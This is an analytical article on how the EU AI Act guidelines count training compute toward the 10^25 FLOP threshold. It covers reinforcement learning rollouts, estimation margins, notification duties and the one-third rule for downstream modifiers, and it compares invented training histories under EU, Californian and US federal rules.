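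The compute used to generate data can be hard to determine. In its April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the Commission's AI Office recognised that a company buying synthetic data may not know how many samples the seller discarded. It proposed accepting a reasonable estimate if the company documented its method. The final guidelines have no special provision for this case, but they allow estimates in general.

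### Counting reinforcement learning

The April draft listed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a part of training that counts toward cumulative compute. The final annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but the Commission probably didn't intend to exclude it. The weight updates in reinforcement learning clearly count, since they change the model's parameters.

Rollouts very probably count as private synthetic data, because a model generates them, the developer trains on them, and they normally stay unpublished. The Commission's example of keeping 10 samples out of 100 also fits the common practice of dropping groups of rollouts from which the model can't learn. Even if "synthetic data" means only datasets prepared before training starts, the general rule still covers rollouts, because the model could not have improved without them. In the worked example, the compute for generating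 all 5 trillion tokens therefore counts, although the developer discarded half of them.

Read literally, the guidelines would let a developer exclude this compute from its total by publishing the rollouts. That would go beyond the exclusion's purpose, since a developer can easily tell its own rollouts from other public data. Few leading developers would want to give their competitors that data anyway.

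Scoring outputs with a reward model probably counts too. The exclusion covers *training* a reward model, not running one, and scoring isn't purely diagnostic because the scores determine how the weights change. The same reasoning applies to running a reference model to limit how far the new model drifts. A developer could argue that neither operation updates the weights or generates data, but those are only the Commission's examples of what counts, and its general rule is broader. On this reading, the broadest count in the worked example should be compared with the 10^25 threshold.

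Some reinforcement-learning methods train a value function alongside the main model. The compute used to update the value function doesn't count toward the main model's cumulative compute, even though the value function can be as large as the main model and so may take about as much compute to update.

The exclusion is harder to understand when the main model also does the scoring. It applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", meaning the model whose compute the provider is adding up. Suppose a provider trains its model to grade answers and then has it grade its own rollouts. That training changed the model's own weights, and weight updates always count. The exclusion is compatible with that rule only if it means that the provider should not count the same training a second time when the model acts as a grader.

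For abandoned runs, the answer depends on what the developer keeps:

- If it discards everything and people only learn from the failure, the run doesn't count.
- If it restarts from a saved copy, the work up to that copy counts, because it is still part of the weights. The lost work after it probably doesn't.
- If it discards the weights but trains another model on the rollouts, the compute for generating those rollouts counts as private synthetic data. The abandoned model's training probably doesn't, since that model has in effect become a distillation parent.

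If a developer runs reinforcement learning five times and releases the best result, the guidelines don't settle whether the compute for the other four runs counts. The four rejected versions resemble the 90 discarded samples in the Commission's example, which count because the developer needed them to find the best ten. They also resemble failed experiments, which don't count. The second comparison seems slightly better because the released weights contain nothing from the other four runs. Still, a developer close to the threshold would have good reason to ask the AI Office.

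### One pre-training run, one model

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run that builds the model's general capabilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as development of the same model, whether before or after release. If another company modifies the model on its own account, the one-third rule applies instead.

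A new product name therefore doesn't restart the count. If SemiAnalysis is right about OpenAI's models, the Commission would count GPT-4o, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series as one model. Outsiders often can't check this because companies seldom reveal which pre-training run a product came from.

Under the AI Office's April draft, a company that modified its own model using more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 threshold, would have created a distinct model with its own systemic risk obligations. The Commission dropped this idea from the final guidelines. The AI Act Service Desk explains that developers constantly make small changes and sometimes release heavily retrained models under new names, and that it is currently hard to say which changes should matter. For now, the Commission prefers the certainty of a single rule.

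This rule can also delay a provider's duties. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, and the Service Desk confirms that a product released today may still get the later deadline if it descends from an older pre-training run. So if GPT-5 descends from GPT-4o, OpenAI could argue that the later deadline applies, even though it released GPT-5 after 2 August 2025.

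The Commission clearly counts training after a model's first release, because it expects providers to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle. This lifecycle rule is in some tension with recital 111, which refers to improvements "prior to deployment", so a provider might argue that later training falls outside the total. However, each new version is still trained before its own deployment.

The guidelines don't settle how to count compute for versions that branch off from the same base model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses 8 × 10^23 to train a programming version and the same amount for a medical one. Each version has received 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the developer has used 1.06 × 10^25 in total. Under SB 53, the two versions would probably count separately. In the EU they are one model, which is a reason to use the combined figure. But the general rule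 counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and neither version gained anything from the other's training.

Once a model has systemic risk, no further compute threshold applies to what its provider does with it. The provider must instead assess and reduce the risks continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before important decisions. If the Commission has accepted an argument that a model above 10^25 FLOP should be exempt, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially, which further training could easily cause.

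### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers may use any method they judge accurate enough, and the European Commission describes two. The hardware method is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's top speed in operations per second and U the average share of that speed the chips achieve. One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 50 percent utilisation, the training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

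The compute estimate for reinforcement learning depends heavily on utilisation, U. Suppose a developer generates rollouts on 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At 10 percent utilisation, this uses about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At 35 percent, a plausible figure for pre-training, it would use 9.0 × 10^24. A provider that applied its pre-training utilisation figure to reinforcement learning could therefore overstate the compute by a factor of 3.5, so it needs to measure utilisation separately for each kind of work.

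The architecture method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For some large language models that use all their parameters for every token, the Commission gives the formula of six times parameters times tokens. Using that formula for rollouts would roughly triple the estimate, because generating a token takes only about a third as many operations as training on one.

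With either method, a floating-point operation counts the same at any precision, so a developer can't reduce its total by training at lower precision. The annex doesn't mention integer arithmetic, which California explicitly counts.

### The 30 percent margin

An estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, in the provider's best judgement. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The April draft was much stricter, presuming approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5 percent.

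If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25 without exceeding the margin. But the legal presumption depends on the compute the provider actually used, which the guidelines can't change, so a provider can't use the margin to deduct 30 percent from its best estimate and stay under the threshold.

The margin is large compared with the amount of compute at stake in most disputes about reinforcement learning. In the worked example, a developer that counted only weight updates would report 2.25 × 10^24 instead of 3.0 × 10^24. The missing compute is 33 percent of the reported figure, just outside the margin. For DeepSeek-R1, the chip-hours suggest that post-training added 5 or 6 percent to pre-training, so a provider could leave it out entirely and stay well within the margin. A provider that knowingly did so could hardly call the result its best judgement,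 but an outside auditor would have trouble telling deliberate omission from error.

Such a wide margin is tolerable when crossing the threshold triggers a notification and a set of safety duties. It would be harder to accept in a training ban, because two developers could do the same amount of training and, through honest errors, end up on opposite sides of the limit.

### When a provider must estimate and notify

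A provider should estimate the cumulative compute, including any later training it plans, before starting the large pre-training run. The reason, given in recital 112, is that companies allocate computing resources well in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold.

In its draft guidelines, the AI Office expected providers to estimate only pre-training compute in advance, because they might not yet know how much they would use afterwards and pre-training still made up the "vast majority" of the total. Under the draft, a developer planning 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would not have had to give notice before the first run. Under the final guidelines, the developer has to notify because the planned total is 1.1 × 10^25.

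If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute, even after release. Suppose the same developer at first plans only the pre-training, then decides a year later to add the reinforcement learning. The two weeks would start when it becomes clear that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before the new training begins.

The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider arrived at it. Providers submit the notification through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can itself designate the model as having systemic risk.

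The exact figure can still matter to a provider above the threshold. If the provider argues that its model isn't among the most advanced, the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, along with evidence such as test scores.

A provider must notify the Commission but does not need its permission to train, so it can start training during the two weeks and continue while the Commission considers its arguments. The duties concern models for the EU market, and the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The AI Act Service Desk treats internal use as placing a model on the market at least when that use is essential to a service for others in the EU or affects people's rights there. A developer that trained a model purely for its own research might therefore have nothing to notify, however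 much compute it used.

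## The EU's one-third rule for companies that modify another's model

Under EU rules, a provider that keeps training its own model adds all the compute to one running total. If a company modifies a model someone else developed, the Commission treats this "downstream modifier" as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This is a relative-increment rule, like the 25 percent rule that California's legislators briefly wrote into SB 1047. For example, pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so another company could add about 10^24 FLOP before it became a provider.

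The one-third rule comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not the AI Act itself. Recital 97 of the Act mentions that companies may modify or fine-tune models into new ones, but gives no conditions. The guidelines add a general test of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third limit is an "indicative criterion" for applying that test.

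It can also be unclear who is modifying the model. The Commission decides this case by case, and an important factor is who controls the weights. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service, the weights stay with that provider. The Commission might therefore attribute the training to the provider and count the compute towards the original model's total.

### When the original compute is unknown

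A modifier knows how much compute it used, but it also needs the figure for the original model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document their computational resources for the authorities, but the FAQ doesn't list this among the information they must give to companies that build on their models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission acknowledged the difficulty.

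If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. For an original model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. A modifier can often estimate an open model's compute from its published size and number of training tokens, so the fixed limits matter most for models whose developers keep those details secret.

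The fixed limits are usually stricter than one-third of the original model's actual compute, because most models in each class used more compute than the threshold for that class. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP but didn't disclose it, the true limit is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the fixed one. A modifier planning a large training run therefore has good reason to ask the developer for the figure.

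A modifier that has the figure must still work out which operations to include in the comparison. The guidelines count the generation of private rollouts only if the original model has systemic risk, and counting it can decide whether a modification crosses the one-third threshold. In the earlier worked example, reinforcement learning came to 25 percent of pre-training compute without generation and 42 percent with it.

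Errors matter more here than under a simple threshold because the rule compares two estimates. The guidelines allow a 30 percent margin for each. If both are wrong by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be anywhere from 18 to 62 percent when the reported ratio is one third.

### What a modifier has to do

If the original model has no systemic risk, the duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document its changes, and its copyright policy and public training-data summary need to cover only the data it used. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The modifier has no duties as a model provider if it keeps the model off the EU market, or if the modified model is too specialised to count as general-purpose.

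The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, starting with notifying the Commission. In its FAQ, the Commission mentions only the lighter duties when discussing significant modifications, so a company that relied on the FAQ could underestimate its obligations.

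### From a fixed amount to a fraction

In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office proposed fixed compute limits for all modifications. A company would have become a provider if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify an ordinary general-purpose model, or more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model with systemic risk. Each limit was a third of the threshold for that class of model. The final rule instead sets the limit at a third of the original model's compute, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) mistakenly attributes to the draft.

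The AI Office would have applied the same amounts to a developer that modified its own model, but the Commission dropped that part. For downstream modifiers, the Commission replaced the fixed limits with a fraction and kept a fixed limit only for cases where the original compute is unknown. The lower fixed limit also rose tenfold because the Commission raised the threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23, a change noted in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission had decided that the first figure was based partly on unrepresentative small models that non-commercial groups had trained only for research.

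| Original model's compute | Draft limit | Final limit | Final limit if the original compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^21 | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^21 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The final rule is much more lenient towards companies that modify very large models. In the last row, a company can add almost 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for an entire frontier model, without becoming a provider.

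The draft had a second test, for original models without systemic risk. A modifier would have had systemic-risk duties if its own compute and the original model's compute together exceeded 10^25, and if it knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office explained that nobody would otherwise have assessed the modified model for systemic risk, since the original provider had no duty to do so.

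The final section on modifiers omits this test, which leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold, but the modification used 22 percent as much compute as the original training. The second company therefore isn't a provider under the one-third criterion, and the first company's model is still below the threshold. This can happen whenever the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still argue that crossing 10^25 is a significant change in systemic risk, but a modifier that checked only the one-third limit would not expect that.

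### Why the limit depends on the original model

The Commission argues that a relative limit treats companies modifying small and large models equally, because training on the same extra data takes more compute when the model is larger. Suppose a developer trains two models on 15 trillion tokens each, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 100 billion. Another company would reach the one-third limit for either model by training it on 5 trillion more tokens. That takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP for the small model and 3 × 10^24 for the large one. If the limit were fixed at 3 × 10^22 FLOP, the company would reach it after training the large model on only 50 billion more tokens.

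This is a good reason for the limit to rise with the number of parameters. But a third of the original compute also rises with the amount of original data, which the argument doesn't justify. The Commission's examples include a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens and one with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion. A modifier could train the first on up to 12 trillion more tokens, but the second on only 6 trillion. A model that has already seen more data might need more new data to change, but the Commission doesn't make that argument.

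The argument also doesn't justify setting the fraction at a third instead of, say, 15 or 25 percent. The Commission says it expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, but it cites no experiment.

### Large changes from small training runs

Much smaller training runs can change a model considerably. MiMo-V2.6-Pro improved markedly at programming through reinforcement learning that probably used less than 2 percent of its pre-training compute. Another company doing the same training would have stayed far below the one-third limit.

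By contrast, using a third more compute for general pre-training might change a model only modestly. At the fourfold annual growth rate mentioned earlier, compute increases by that much in about two and a half months. The effect of added compute depends heavily on the kind of training, which a single fraction doesn't reflect.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) raise similar doubts in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They point out that some fine-tuning methods need much less compute than others. Low-rank adaptation, for example, trains small added matrices instead of all the original weights. They also write that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. Removing safeguards may likewise take very little compute, which was one of the Californian committee's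 concerns about SB 1047.

The study also weakens one of the Commission's reasons for the one-third limit. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above that limit will change systemic risk, so the modifier should assess the change. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for predicting the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. If they are right, the original provider may not be able to foresee the effects of much smaller modifications either.

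The Commission answers such objections by saying that the criterion is only indicative and that it will always assess the individual case. In principle, a company that used a thousandth of the original compute to remove the safeguards from a model with systemic risk could become its provider. But the FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with using more than a third of the original compute. A company below that limit therefore has little way of knowing in advance whether the Commission will treat it as a provider.

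### Classifying models by their behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. Testers would score the original and modified models on four broad cognitive abilities and add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here a is the original model's score for an ability and b is the modified model's. If one score rises from 3 to 4, another falls from 2 to 1 and the rest stay the same, d is 2. The modified model would count as new if d exceeded a set limit. Because d is a sum, several small modifications add up to the same distance as one large one, as long as each ability's score keeps moving in the same direction.

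The other option is to compare the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If observed agreement is 0.8 and expected agreement is 0.5, the similarity is 0.6. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more than two independent models would. This method can detect narrow changes, but the result depends strongly on the choice of questions.

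Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because general-purpose models are defined by their broad range of tasks. Under these scores, a model that improved at only a few specific tasks would not count as new. That is a serious weakness for judging risk, since fine-tuning a model on weapons knowledge might barely change its general abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave aside the question of when a modification creates systemic risk. They suggest that future work also measure a model's propensities (how it tends to behave), because a model can become riskier without becoming more capable.

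The study sets no limit for either measure, leaving that as a policy choice. Testing is slower and more expensive than counting compute, and a regulator can test the modified model only after training is done. The study therefore accepts that a simpler measure such as compute could be useful, but only if experiments show that it predicts changes in behaviour. In these experiments, researchers would vary the amount of training across several models for each common method of modification and compare the results with the change in ability scores. The study appeared three months after the guidelines. It doesn't test the one-third figure or represent the Commission's position.

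### Who might have crossed the limit

When the European Commission wrote the rule in 2025, it expected few modifications to use more than a third of the original model's compute, but thought the number might grow. In its FAQ, it also calls a third a "high threshold" that most fine-tuning will not reach. Even a substantial modification can fall far below it. Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra used under 1 percent of the original model's compute.

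Cursor's Composer 1.5 is more likely to exceed the one-third threshold, since its reinforcement learning reportedly used more compute than its base model's pre-training. If another company trained that base model and Cursor offers Composer 1.5 in the EU, Cursor would probably count as its provider. This assumes that the report is correct and that Cursor's compute would still exceed a third of the base model's if both totals included only the operations the Commission counts.

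The Commission may settle such cases without a public decision. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough.

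## The same training histories under each rule

For Composer 1.5, the EU's one-third rule compares the compute Cursor used for reinforcement learning with the compute used to train the base model. California's law adds the two, while the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal used only the size of each run. A few invented training histories help show when these differences change the result.

### The rules as formulas

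Let B be the compute used to train the base model, a₁, a₂ and so on the compute of each later run, and T the threshold.

| Rule | Condition | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Per-run | B > T, or any single a > T | Commerce's proposal, with T = 10^26 |
| Fixed-increment | B > T, or a ≥ F if the base model is already covered | SB 1047, with T = 10^26 and F = 3 × 10^25, plus cost tests |
| Cumulative | B + a₁ + a₂ + … > T | SB 53 and the AI Diffusion rule, with T = 10^26; the EU AI Act, with T = 10^25 |
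| Relative-increment | a > r × B | The EU guidelines for downstream modifiers, with r = 1/3 |

The 2023 executive order fits two formulas: B > T if only the original run counts, and the cumulative one if all training does.

The relative-increment rule has no absolute threshold. A company can trigger it with a very small model, or avoid triggering it while adding almost 10^26 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^26.

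### Five cases

The amounts below include generating and scoring rollouts.

1. One developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.
2. One developer has a model trained with 2 × 10^26 and gives it three reinforcement-learning runs of 2.5 × 10^25 each.
3. A company downloads a published model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 and trains it with another 10^25.
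4. A developer publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^25. Three other companies work on it in turn, and each adds 30 percent to what it received. The total rises to 6.5 × 10^25, then 8.5 × 10^25, then 1.1 × 10^26.
5. A developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 and never releases it. It uses 5 × 10^24 to generate private training data with that model, and 6 × 10^25 to train a small model on the data.

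The table shows whether the later training in each case (or the small model in case 5) gives the company doing it a new duty because of the amount of compute. In case 4, that company is the last of the three. "Clear" means that the answer follows from the rule's text, and "open" means that a company or regulator could reasonably argue for a different answer. The EU row uses amounts a tenth as large because, at full size, every original run here would already exceed 10^25.

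| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Open | No, clear | Open | Open | No, clear |
| Commerce's proposal | Probably no, open | No, clear | No, clear | No, clear | No, clear |
| AI Diffusion rule | Yes, clear | No, clear | No, clear | Probably yes, open | Yes, clear |
| SB 1047 | Open | Open | No, clear | Probably no, open | Probably no, open |
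| SB 53 | Yes, clear | No, clear | Probably no, open | Probably no, open | No, clear |
| EU rules, amounts divided by ten | Yes, clear | No, clear | Probably no, open | Probably no, open | No, clear |
| 15 percent proposal | Yes, clear | No, clear | No, clear | Probably yes, open | Not covered by the 15 percent rule |

### Case 1: pre-training, then reinforcement learning

This is an ordinary way to build a model. The two stages total 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so SB 53 covers the developer even though neither stage reaches 10^26 alone. The AI Diffusion rule would have required a licence to send the unpublished weights abroad.

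Under Commerce's proposal, by contrast, the developer would probably not have had to send a notice, unless Commerce treated both stages as one run.

The result under SB 53 depends on how much of the reinforcement learning is counted. If it has the same proportions as the earlier worked example, weight updates account for 1.5 × 10^25 of the 4 × 10^25. A developer that counted only those updates would report a total of 9.5 × 10^25 and stay under the threshold. Adding rollout generation raises the total to 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. In the EU, where private rollouts very probably count, the developer of the smaller version would be at 1.05 × 10^25 even if it left out the grader and the reference model.

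SB 1047 is harder to apply. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations isn't covered, so reinforcement learning on it would not be fine-tuning under the bill's definition. It could then only be ordinary training, which is an argument for adding its compute to the pre-training total. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude instead that later training would not have counted unless the base model was already covered.

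Even if both stages count, the model also has to pass the $100 million cost test. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the training costs $84 million. But reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so its operations can cost more. The model would pass the test if they cost about 1.6 times as much as those in pre-training.

### Case 2: several runs below the limit

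The base model already puts this developer under every rule. The extra training would trigger nothing new under Commerce's proposal, even if its three runs counted as one, because they total only 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

SB 53 has no second compute threshold, so a new duty could arise only from releasing a "substantially modified version". According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer would have to summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report for that version. Under the EU rules, the three runs are part of the same model's lifecycle.

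Splitting does make a difference under SB 1047. Each run is just below the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but two together use 5 × 10^25. If the runs count separately, a developer could add 10^26 operations to a covered model in four such runs without creating a new covered model. The developer would avoid few obligations this way, since it would still be responsible for the original model and its derivatives.

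The consequences are larger if another company does the three runs, because that company would have no duties as a developer under SB 1047. The original developer would remain responsible for the model, even after the other company had trained it for a further 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

In the EU, the same change raises the question of whether to add the runs together. Each uses 12.5 percent of the base model's compute, but the three together use 37.5 percent, which is over the limit of a third. The European Commission's guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and don't specify whether one company's successive modifications count as one. Adding them up seems the more sensible reading, because otherwise a company could save the weights shortly before reaching the limit and call any further training a new modification.

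### Case 3: a change of ownership

Training the finished model took 1.05 × 10^26 operations in total, but the company that finished it performed less than a tenth of them. Neither company did a training run above 10^26 operations, so Commerce's proposal would not have required either to file a notice.

The AI Diffusion rule added the original training to the total, but it also had an allowance for published models (2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent). The company in case 3 is within both limits, so the dispute about what the percentage refers to doesn't affect it. SB 1047 would not have applied either, even if the original training counted, because the whole training history costs about $74 million at the 2024 price.

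Under SB 53, the result is a frontier model, but the second company probably isn't a frontier developer. The act gives this reading some further support. In its yearly review, California's Department of Technology must aim for a definition that covers developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier". That condition would be redundant if every developer of a frontier model were at the frontier. The Legislature also wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it added that their models may become dangerous enough to need further legislation.

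The EU result is similar when the compute amounts are a tenth as large. The model's total passes 10^25, but the second company adds only 10.5 percent, so it probably isn't a provider.

The guidelines contain an exception that could change this. If the original developer makes the model available only outside the EU and has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. That company could then have difficulty relying on the one-third limit, because all of a provider's own later training counts towards one total.

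Now suppose that ownership changes in case 1 instead, and a second company does the reinforcement learning. In California, neither company would have used 10^26 operations, so SB 53 would go from clearly applying to probably not applying. In the EU, the second company would have used half as much compute as the original training, so it would become the provider of a model with a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10^25 operations and would have to notify the Commission. Selling a model between the two stages could therefore take both companies out of SB 53, but it would not avoid the EU's notification requirement as long as the second stage used more than a third of the first stage's compute.

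Hiring a contractor is different from selling, because in the EU the contractor's compute counts towards the hiring company's own total.

### Case 4: a chain of companies

The compute grows 2.2-fold in this case, since 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2. The model passes 10^26 operations during the third company's training, although that company used only 2.5 × 10^25 itself. Under SB 53, the model is again a frontier model, but probably none of the companies is a frontier developer.

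For the AI Diffusion rule, suppose the first two companies publish their weights and the third does not. The third company's addition is 2.54 × 10^25 operations before rounding, slightly over the fixed allowance of 2.5 × 10^25, so the company would probably need a licence. But if the 25 percent refers to the new total, the allowance is 2.75 × 10^25 and the company would not need one, even though the number of operations is the same.

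The denominator in the EU rule is also unclear, because the guidelines don't specify which model in a chain is the "original". If each company compares its training compute with that of the model it received, each has added 30 percent and none is a provider. The Commission's method for counting reused weights supports this reading, since it includes earlier companies' training in the received model's total.

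However, the guidelines also distinguish downstream modifiers from the "original provider". The first company's addition was too small to make it a provider, so the only provider at that point is the developer of the published model. If the second company has to measure its training against the published model, its share rises from 30 to 39 percent and it becomes a provider. The third company would then presumably measure its training against the second company's model, which puts its share back at 30 percent. So even this stricter reading may leave nobody with systemic-risk duties for the final model, unless every company has to measure against the published model.

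If the denominator is the received model's compute, the allowance grows with every step. If eight companies in turn each added just under a third, the total would reach almost ten times the original compute, since (4/3)^8 ≈ 9.99. Eight unrelated companies are unlikely to do this by accident, because it would be expensive and each would need access to the previous one's weights.

A group could plan such a chain, which the EU partly addresses. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, so all the training would belong to one model. SB 1047 defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", as New York and Illinois now do. Under that definition, the companies' fine-tuning of a covered model could have been counted together. The definition would have helped less in case 4, where the base model isn't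 covered and the three additions total only 6 × 10^25.

### Case 5: a small model with a large teacher

Training the small model takes 6 × 10^25 operations, or 6.5 × 10^25 including data generation. Both totals are under 10^26, so the dispute over whether SB 53 counts synthetic data doesn't matter here. At a tenth of this scale, the EU total is 6.5 × 10^24, because the guidelines count the compute used to generate the private data but not the teacher's own training.

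The AI Diffusion rule would have included the teacher's compute. If most of the small model's training used the private data, the model's total compute would be 2.65 × 10^26, four times the EU-style count. The two methods differ only in how far back they trace compute.

Under SB 1047, a derivative had to be a copy of a covered model. A small model with newly trained weights isn't a copy in the ordinary sense, so the bill probably would not have applied to it. Pistillo and Villalobos, however, thought the derivative category could have included some models trained with the help of a covered one.

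Keeping the small model below the threshold doesn't remove the developer's duties for the large one. In California, the company is already a frontier developer because it trained the teacher. Under the executive order, it would have had to report that training. The EU might have nothing to regulate if the teacher remains a pure research model, an arrangement Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" teacher. They note that its success depends on whether authorities check unreleased models.

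JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) observes that distillation can produce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the usual compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering the small model whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Either approach would cover the developer in case 5.

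The evidence for the factor of ten is weak. Several of the paper's examples compare the size of a small model with that of the larger model that taught it. The language model TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. But a smaller model takes less compute to train whether or not it has a teacher. A fairer comparison is with a model of equal performance trained without a teacher, and the paper's chart shows a saving of 60 percent, or a factor of 2.5, over such a model. Some of the paper's other evidence is closer to ten, but it comes from reinforcement learning with older kinds of agents, not from modern language models.

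They propose a similar discount for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. Published experiments report that this takes between 20 and 76 percent less compute than training the larger model from scratch. A cumulative rule would count the compute from both stages without adjusting for this reduction. For the largest reduction, they suggest an American threshold of 2 × 10^25 operations.

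This would penalise some developers for a small gain. A developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations and saved 20 percent would have a model equivalent to one trained from scratch with about 3.8 × 10^25. The lower threshold would cover that model but not one trained from scratch with 9 × 10^25. Better data and better algorithms also save compute, but using them doesn't lower a developer's threshold.

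### What the 15 percent limit changes

The 15 percent proposal for fine-tuning combines a relative limit with a cumulative threshold. If a is the sum of all later training, the formula is:

counted compute = B if a ≤ 0.15 × B, and B + a if a > 0.15 × B

In case 1, the later training is 50 percent of the original, so all of it counts and the model exceeds 10^26. In case 3, it is 10.5 percent, so none of it counts. Each company in case 4 adds 30 percent, which brings the final model over the threshold. However, the proposal doesn't specify whether the last company is responsible for the others' training. Case 2 starts above the threshold, so the limit has no effect.

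Because the formula counts either none of the later training or all of it, the total jumps at the limit. For a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, it works like this:

| Later training | Share of original | Counted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 5.6% | 9 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| 1.3 × 10^25 | 14.4% | 9 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| 1.4 × 10^25 | 15.6% | 1.04 × 10^26 | 1.04 × 10^26 |

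Between the last two rows, the developer does 10^24 more operations, but the counted total rises by fourteen times that amount. A developer near the limit would therefore have a strong reason to stop just short of it.

Still, the jump matters only for a narrow range of models. A model pre-trained with less than about 8.7 × 10^25 operations can't reach 10^26 without adding more than 15 percent, so the proposal gives the same answer as a plain cumulative rule. Above that, a developer can go past 10^26 uncounted, but only up to an actual total of 1.15 × 10^26. The proposal also reduces the burden of counting less than Pistillo and Villalobos hoped, because a developer still has to track small fine-tuning runs to know when they add up to 15 percent.

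Their mistaken example, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, would have a total of only 1.7 × 10^25 at the limit. Their estimate that exceeding the limit would cost over $15 million has the same problem, because it is 15 percent of the cost of a model already at 10^26. At the same price per operation, exceeding the limit would cost about $2.3 million for the model in their example.

### Have developers done this?

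Pistillo and Villalobos treat these routes as possibilities. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argued that a compute threshold gives providers an incentive to optimise models to fall below it without making them less dangerous, but they name no developer that has sized or split its training to avoid a threshold.

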